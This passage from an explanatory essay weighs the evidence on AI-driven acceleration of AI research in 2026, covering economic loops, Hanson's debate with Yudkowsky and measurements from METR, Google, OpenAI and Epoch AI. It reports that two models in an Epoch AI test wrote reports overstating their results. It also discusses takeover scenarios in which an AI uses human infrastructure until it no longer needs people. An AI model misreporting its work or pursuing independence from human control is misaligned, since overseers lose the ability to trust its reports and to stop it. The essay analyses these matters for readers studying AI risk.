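For the economy as a whole, the loop is far weaker. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Spending on AI also can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. If it started at 1 per cent of world output and doubled every year while output stood still, it would equal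 all of world output in less than seven years. Before then, AI would have to make the economy grow much faster, or its own growth would slow.

An explosion driven by these loops would involve a whole civilisation. A human-level system might start it by being worth buying in large numbers, but the acceleration would take place across factories, power stations and millions of customers. It would probably begin more slowly than a software explosion but could go much further, because the supply of computing would grow along with the supply of researchers.

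### How fast people and organisations change

Income from AI depends on people finding uses for it, which can take much longer than building it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. In their example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients.

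Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such delays as permanent. They want researchers to ask whether drug testing could be made faster, for instance by doing more of it on computers. They are equally critical of people who regard existing institutions as fixed and people who assume that a superintelligence would simply remove the obstacles.

Narayanan and Kapoor had set out much of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. The paper compared AI with electricity and the internet, which both transformed society while people and institutions kept control of their use. Factory owners took decades to get much benefit from electric motors, because they first had to redesign factories built around a single steam engine.

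Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that the loop through the whole economy will run as fast as it does in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, but a much weaker reason to doubt the software loop. An AI company can use its own model for research without a regulator's approval or any customers, and its staff are among the keenest users of AI anywhere. If the software loop is strong enough on its own, it could run well ahead of the rest of society. But if it needs ever more chips, the company will have to earn or borrow the money for them, and slow adoption will hold the loop back.

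### Hanson's case against a single winner

In a late 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that if growth comes from a whole economy, one AI project will find it hard to leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky thought that one project might improve its AI so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected something more like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the comparison: gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, but industrialisation didn't happen at any single moment.

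Hanson attributes growth to many small innovations by different people, who sell one another their products, copy one another's methods and take what they know to new jobs. A firm that makes a better tool gains from it, but so do its customers and, before long, its competitors. The firm also depends on thousands of improvements made by others. For one project to outgrow the world, its own discoveries would have to be worth more to it than everything it could get by trading with everybody else.

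Hanson's argument allows for very fast growth. In a 2008 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, he suggested that the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, might double every week to every month once machines could replace human workers. But in his 1998 essay *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he argued that a technology that sped up growth this much would have to greatly raise the return on even the worst project that investors were willing to fund, which means improving almost every kind of investment. A machine that can do any person's job might meet that condition, because nearly every business needs labour.

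Hanson's hopes for Cyc as a route to AI turned out badly. Cyc's staff had been typing common-sense facts into a computer since 1984. Yudkowsky dismissed the project, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of their debate, sides with him and notes that modern systems do not need it. Hanson was still partly right about knowledge, since language models depend on an enormous stock of it, even though people did not have to type it in.

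His argument about trade has held up better so far. AI companies hire each other's researchers and buy chips from the same suppliers, and by late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had models of broadly similar ability. The argument would be weaker if most discoveries came from a company's own AI systems, which competitors can't hire. A company with many AI systems doing research might get most of the benefits of a wide research community without sharing its results.

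Faster growth also makes a lead of the same length more valuable. If AI ability doubles every year, a company six months ahead of its nearest rival is 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the company 64 times as capable, even though its rival is improving just as fast. So even if Hanson is right that no project will grow much faster than the economy as a whole, one company could still end up far more powerful than the rest.

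### Using the civilisation that already exists

Chollet observes that AI is the product of a whole civilisation, which may suggest that AI would have to recreate that civilisation before it could improve itself. Yudkowsky and Soares reply on the If Anyone Builds It website that they expect an AI to "piggyback on human infrastructure" for as long as it needs to. It would already be running on our computers, so it would not have to invent chips or industrial machines. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed us.

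But Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about a superintelligence. A human-level system would first have to become one, using chips that people made and chose to give it. Even an AI that took control of a chip factory would get chips no faster than the factory's owners had until it improved the process or built more factories.

Their main point is still correct, and it applies equally to an AI that cooperates with people and pays for what it uses. A new engineer at an AI company does not have to build a power station before starting work. The record of human invention shows that AI research depends on an economy, but to conclude that the economy will hold AI back, one must also show that AI's needs will grow faster than the economy can meet them.

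A company can depend completely on its electricity supplier without being slowed down, as long as there is enough power. Dependence on ASML works the same way. If ASML's machines stopped arriving tomorrow, TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it has, and AI companies could keep using the chips they had already bought. The interruption would hurt the chip-production loop within a year or two, but it would hardly affect the software loop until existing chips began to wear out, provided that AI research could manage without additional computing.

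In other cases the economy would slow AI down even while it kept supplying everything AI needed. An AI that needs ten times as much computing power to test its next idea has to wait for someone to build the extra computers. A drug that an AI designs in an afternoon still needs years of trials. No amount of existing infrastructure removes these delays, though better simulations and different rules could shorten some.

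Dependence can also give people a way to stop AI, even where it does not slow AI down. A data centre stops running within moments of losing its power supply, and local residents have already prevented some from being built. Governments and electricity companies therefore have influence over an AI company for as long as it depends on them, however quickly its software is improving. They would have to use that influence in time, and during a software explosion they might have only months to notice what was happening and decide what to do.

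## What has been measured of AI doing AI research

In autumn 2026 two measurements of AI's effect on AI research gave very different results. Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly. In November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Observers had already disagreed about the growing use of AI in AI research, with some taking it as evidence that full automation is coming and others seeing AI as one more software tool. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on an expert workshop in July 2025, describes both views.

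### Anthropic's faster pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. The company supplied test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on staff and computing, and internal surveys. About 15 employees also gave interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

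The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the company's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods of analysis, and an estimate of 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.

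It also depends on models the public has never seen. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks these models rule out the view that Anthropic made a single jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue for that view, and outsiders can't check whether the unreleased models rule it out.

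METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI. If the pace of progress has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 per cent without AI, so AI would be making progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR finds a marked acceleration surprising because, with diminishing returns, it would probably take a remarkable increase in some input other than training compute. AI labour could be that input.

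The estimate could be too high. It covers only tasks that a program or language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. METR also says that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, in which case some of the acceleration is a return to normal. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, so an average over the whole year would understate the current pace.

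The larger problem is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could give others "a road map" for going faster. METR says much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. METR's estimate deserves more weight than a company's claims about itself, but less than a result that other researchers could reproduce.

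### Google's steady line

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index kept rising at the same steady rate as before. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

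The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later. He told the Financial Times that AI's help in developing its successors was driving the recent leap in the ability of Google's models, according to Mathur (2026), *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) adds that he also linked AI's help to a faster launch schedule. Neither report gives a figure.

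OpenAI's numbers fall between Google's and Anthropic's. On its internal version of the Epoch index, leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives both figures. OpenAI's figure is about 17 per cent higher, but this may not reflect a real acceleration, because the two periods overlap and the data differ.

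All of these statements could be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to research without making it faster than before if the problems are also getting harder. Suppose a laboratory's progress would have slowed by 30 per cent over a year without AI, and AI made its research about 1.4 times as fast. The two effects would cancel out, and the laboratory's index would show a straight line. Its chief could still truthfully call AI a major factor in its gains.

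The companies may also differ in how they use AI. Anthropic's staff had unreleased models stronger than anything on sale, and may have given them more of the work. But the leading companies' models are broadly similar in ability, so it would be odd if AI doubled the pace at one company and had no effect at another for long. Some of the gap probably comes from measurement. METR's data give an estimate of 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included, which is much easier to reconcile with a steady trend at Google than an estimate of 2.

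Google's two explanations of its gains are harder to reconcile. Its October report attributed Argon's score to computing and investment, while Kavukcuoglu emphasised AI, though he may have had later models in mind. An executive's remark in an interview about new products is much weaker evidence than an index the company had tracked over time.

### Why the share of code is a poor measure

Anthropic has said that AI writes about 80 per cent of its code. Writing code is only part of research, so this figure is weak evidence of how much faster the research goes. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 per cent of their time writing code. If AI now writes 80 per cent of that code and the researcher spends no time on it, they get about 1.5 times as much done. If checking and correcting the code takes half of the time saved, they get about 1.2 times as much done. Research also needs computing power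 for experiments, so the whole company speeds up by less than its researchers do.

Google illustrates the gap between code and progress, since AI wrote most of its production code while its index stayed on trend. The company put AI's share of the code at 75 per cent in April 2026, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since called the number "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

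The total amount of code is more informative than the share written by AI, though it can also mislead. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that the growth in Anthropic's code output was consistent with AI making its researchers more than twice as productive. If half their work were not coding, and extra code were useless without more of that other work, they would have little reason to more than double their code output. But AI might use twice as much code as a person to do the same thing. It might also produce code nobody would have bothered to write before, worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as normal code. Or researchers might simply enjoy making it. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

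Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them also need checking. In METR's early-2026 survey, technical workers estimated that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. But in METR's controlled trial between February and June 2025, experienced open-source programmers took about 20 per cent longer when they used AI. The two groups were different, so the results don't strictly conflict. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers, but it could not get a reliable answer, largely because many programmers no longer wanted to take part if it meant working without AI.

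Anthropic's staff now report far larger gains. According to The Indian Express, users of the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Kwa guessed that the overall pace of research would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive, which implies an elasticity of about 0.55. At that elasticity, a 12-fold gain would make progress about four times as fast, which is above METR's plausible range. The staff are probably overestimating, but timing may explain part of the gap, because the newest model has only just arrived and the work people do with it today will improve models that don't exist yet.

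OpenAI asked researchers a better question, which was what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports median answers of 40 per cent of the team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. If a team lost 40 per cent of its members, the rest would have to be about 1.7 times as productive to get the same amount done. That is far below 12, although the researchers were at a different company and used different models. People may also be less willing to exaggerate when their answer means giving up colleagues, even hypothetically.

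### What agents do without help

To find out how much of the research AI could do alone, someone has to give an AI a research problem and leave it to work, because company-wide figures can't show this.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI based on a recent human invention, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked models that had never seen the technique to invent something that worked as well. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the technique, so their attempts did not test invention. Even with that knowledge, they did not fully solve the task.

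The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the human method was a published success and many human attempts at new methods also fail. A fairer comparison would give many human teams the same problem and budget. The comparison also covers only one technique. But the low scores fit a finding from the AI company Prime Intellect, which had several models try to improve a measured result step by step, without internet access. Some models were much better researchers than others, but every successful ingredient resembled something already in the literature.

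In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on longer research projects. They gave it the central questions from two papers that human researchers had written but not yet made public, one about the personalities that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. The agent had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on using the model and a separate allowance of chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

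They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had completed all the engineering, including repairing crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing finished documents. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, and neither spent half of its $3,000 budget. When AI reviewers pointed out serious faults, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, though a researcher might have started again.

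The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers, which may have made them harsher. But the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues had collected predictions beforehand. Most respondents expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which did not happen, and the median respondent gave them a 30 per cent chance of writing at least one acceptable paper.

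Engineering at full scale is harder. At OpenAI, agents succeed at 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involve launching one and 25 per cent of those that involve writing the code that serves models to users. They are improving quickly, though. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI estimated these rates from its own staff's work, and the mix of tasks that staff gave to agents may have changed.

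Agents can also do some development work that has a clear goal. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for Luna, another OpenAI model, from a fairly vague prompt. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but Luna is smaller than Sol, and people had already worked out how to do that kind of training.

At the companies, people still supply most of the judgement that agents lacked in these tests. OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though some who worked on the first stage of training had developed ideas together with an agent. RAND, an American research institute, found in October 2026 that no AI system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda. Anthropic's June statement, which The Decoder also reports, put people's share of directional decisions at only a single-digit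 percentage. This can be consistent with RAND's finding, because a project involves many small decisions about direction and very few about what to study, so people could make only one decision in twenty and still set the agenda.

These failures are compatible with a doubling of Anthropic's pace. A company can speed up without an agent that does research alone if its staff can choose the questions and hand over the engineering. Some of the most valuable work may also be improving a known score step by step, which agents do well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work of developing leading models is like this. If most of it is, their test is weak evidence of how fast the companies developing those models can go.

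### What is speeding up

Anthropic's improvement came from a company with skilled staff, data centres and thousands of agents, not from one system improving itself. METR's interviewees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that agents working alone would soon contribute more. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that a single human-level system would be enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't refute it either, because none of the tested systems had the research judgement of a capable person.

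The measurements also suggest that even heavy use of present-day AI speeds up research only a little. According to the Russian report, the average OpenAI researcher's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day in October, up from 0.5. If an agent's day were worth as much as a researcher's, this would equal having 6.7 times as many researchers. With a duplication penalty of 0.5, progress would be about 2.6 times as fast. OpenAI's index does not show a speedup near that size. Most of those agent-days must be worth much less than a human day, or the agents must be short of computing power for experiments, although the index may take some months to reflect the change.

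If METR is right, AI can noticeably speed up research before it can replace a researcher. People working with less capable agents could therefore reach self-sustaining acceleration before there is a human-level system, let alone a million copies of one. The doubled pace of Anthropic's index doesn't show that this has happened, because Anthropic's staff and computing were also growing, and the change could be a one-off. If the index keeps rising at the same doubled rate until late 2027, AI will have given research a lasting boost without an explosion. If the rate doubles again with no extra growth in staff or chips, an explosion will look much more likely.

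Other observations would help to separate the positions:

- The case for one human-level system would gain most if a single agent, or a handful, repeatedly found training methods as good as the best human ones on a modest budget, and then used them to build a better successor. Epoch AI's test is a small version of this, and a score near 100 per cent on many unfamiliar methods would be hard for the other side to explain.
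- The case for a population of copies predicts that a company could hold its chips and human staff fixed, add more agents by making them more efficient, and see its progress keep accelerating. It would be in trouble if agents went on multiplying as they have at OpenAI while the indexes stayed close to their old trends.
- If invention depends on a whole civilisation, progress should follow the supply of chips, money and outside ideas much more closely than the number of agents. A company with excellent agents but no new chips would soon slow down. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, which counts against this view in the short run, but its understanding of them changed several times as it received more detail.

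### What experts expect

Researchers disagree about how far the process will go. In 2025 Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth. In more recent interviews by the consultancy Gladstone AI, most researchers expected recursive self-improvement within three to twelve months, according to Hindustan Times. Pichai told a podcast that Google was "pretty far from the end state", while its co-founder Sergey Brin said it was starting to get onto the treadmill. Both statements could be true, because people use the term "recursive self-improvement" so loosely.

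The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Its forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave such AI only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecast depends on that estimate being right and the trend continuing.
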